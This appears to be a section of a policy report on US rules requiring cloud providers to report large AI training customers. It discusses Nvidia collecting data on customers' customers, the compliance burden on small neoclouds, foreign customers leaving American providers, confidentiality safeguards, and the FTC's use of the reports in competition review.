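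The US remote access rule gives Nvidia a reason to ask its cloud partners about their customers. Nvidia had already begun telling partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 3 November 2026). After the rule came out, some sellers went further and refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

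Nvidia was asking small cloud companies for their customers' names in July 2023, so export controls can't be the whole explanation. Sumability's *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers' Customers* (2023) noted that the names could let Nvidia favour some AI start-ups over others. While chips are scarce, a company that knows who is waiting for them can influence which developers grow.

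Nvidia has commercial interests in these companies. It agreed to rent 18,000 of its own chips back from the neocloud Lambda for $1.5 billion, which made it Lambda's biggest customer (Mascarenhas and Gardizy, *Nvidia to Pay $1.5 Billion to Rent Back Its Own Chips*). If Lambda has to list its other customers, Nvidia will learn about companies that compete with it for Lambda's machines.

A list of customers and their capacity needs is less detailed than a set of bills, but Nvidia gets it before the chips are installed. If many neoclouds comply, Nvidia can add up a customer's orders across providers, which no government agency can currently do. This weakens the objection that reporting to a regulator would expose customers to an entirely new risk, because Nvidia is already collecting similar information and no reporting law limits what it does with it.

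Nvidia's lists may also give officials another way to get the information. The Stored Communications Act's ban on volunteering records probably doesn't cover these lists, because Nvidia isn't providing the cloud service. BIS could ask Nvidia for the names, and Nvidia could hand them over unless its contracts forbade it.

### Small providers and foreign customers

Compliance has fixed costs, so it tends to favour big companies. Every provider that has to report needs someone who understands the rule, a system that adds up each customer's use, and legal advice. Amazon can spread these costs over millions of customers. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes many neoclouds as young companies with a lot of debt. They have less room for extra costs.

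The burden depends mainly on the reporting threshold. If providers have to report only customers who use more than 7 million chip-hours a year, a provider with fewer than about 800 chips would never have to report one. At $3 per chip-hour, 800 chips bring in about $21 million a year. Employing a compliance officer for $200,000 would use about 1% of that revenue, which is noticeable but bearable. Identity checks on every foreign customer, which made up most of the estimated cost of the 2024 rule, would be much harder for a small provider to afford.

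Penalties could harm competition more than the paperwork would. The 2024 proposal allowed a $432 million fine for failing to report Kestrel's lease. Amazon could survive a fine of that size, but a neocloud might go bankrupt, so it might refuse to serve any large foreign start-up. Those customers would then have to rent from the three biggest providers, which sell competing models. Capping fines based on the provider's revenue would reduce this risk.

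Foreign customers could also leave American providers, as AWS and others warned in 2024. The events of November 2026 show how quickly the market can react, though they involved a restriction on customers rather than a duty to report them. After Nvidia set its limit on Chinese business, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quoted someone at a foreign cloud company who predicted that it would "definitely hurt business". After the government's rule followed, owners put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for resale, Faisal reports, and the price of renting one fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19 an hour.

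A reporting duty would probably cause a much smaller reaction, because customers would only be named in a confidential report and could keep their chips. Existing customers would also have to rewrite software to switch providers, especially if they use chips that only one provider offers. A new customer like Kestrel could instead choose a European provider before writing any code, if it can find one with 30,000 chips to spare. The United States would then lose the revenue and any record of the run, so a rule that drives away even a few large customers could leave its government knowing less than before.

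### Keeping reports confidential

Zitron's sources and documents show that billing figures can leak without government involvement. A regulator's files would still be a more attractive target than one provider's, because they would hold figures for many competing developers. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose confidential business information without authorisation. That may deter most of them, but it didn't prevent the leak of the Treasury's suspicious activity reports.

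The safest protection is to collect less. A high threshold keeps most start-ups out of the files entirely, though the companies still covered have the most valuable secrets. Lawmakers can also limit how much detail is reported. Officials need start and end times to check the remote access rule, but a threshold based on yearly chip-hours can work with one total per customer, sent some months after the year ends. By then, most of the runs it covers would probably have led to a public release or been abandoned. The delay would be unacceptable if officials wanted to intervene during a run, so a law would have to make clear whether that was its purpose.

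To stop providers from misusing what they collect, a law could bar employees who prepare reports from sharing them with anyone who builds or sells AI models. The provider would log everyone who opened a file, and an auditor could check the log. But senior executives oversee both groups, and the log wouldn't show what people said in meetings. The law would also have to cover providers' partnership contracts with AI developers, because a provider could otherwise use them to obtain the same information.

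Direct filing with the regulator would work better for the most sensitive facts. Heron would tell the regulator what it was training and when it expected to finish, and its provider would send only the company's name, the chip models and the chip-hours. The provider would never see Heron's plans, and the regulator could still check Heron's report against an independent source, which it couldn't do if developers did all the reporting. The regulator would have more work, though, and Heron would still have to trust the government with its secrets.

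Regulators could publish or share aggregated figures instead of individual reports, but with so few large customers, a total can still reveal one company's usage. If a published total covers only Heron and one competitor, each can subtract its own chip-hours and learn the other's exactly. Statistical agencies usually withhold such figures for that reason. FTC staff also blacked out names and numbers in their study to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which cloud company did what. The report acknowledges that confidentiality may limit public analysis.

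### Using the reports to examine market power

Reporting could also help competition if every provider had to do it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia already know a good deal about who has computing power and who is short of it, while competition authorities mostly have to request this information. For example, the FTC ordered companies to provide information in January 2024 and published its findings a year later, using company documents that were by then at least four months old.

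The staff wanted to know whether a provider might reserve scarce chips for a developer it had invested in. In one internal document, a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips. In another document, from 2023, a company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Regular reports in a standard format would show whether a provider's partners were getting a growing share of its chips.

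However, the FTC could answer only part of that question from a report designed to find large training runs. The report would omit start-ups that a provider turned away, because they used no chip-hours, and it wouldn't need to include prices. The FTC would have to request both kinds of information, and each would make the files more sensitive.

Developers would want a promise that the reports would be used only for AI safety before they disclosed their plans, and sharing the reports with the FTC would also conflict with that promise. It would be better to give competition officials yearly totals for each provider's partners and other customers, and require them to use their own legal powers to get anything more. Officials could then see if one developer was getting most of the new chips, but not what anyone was training.
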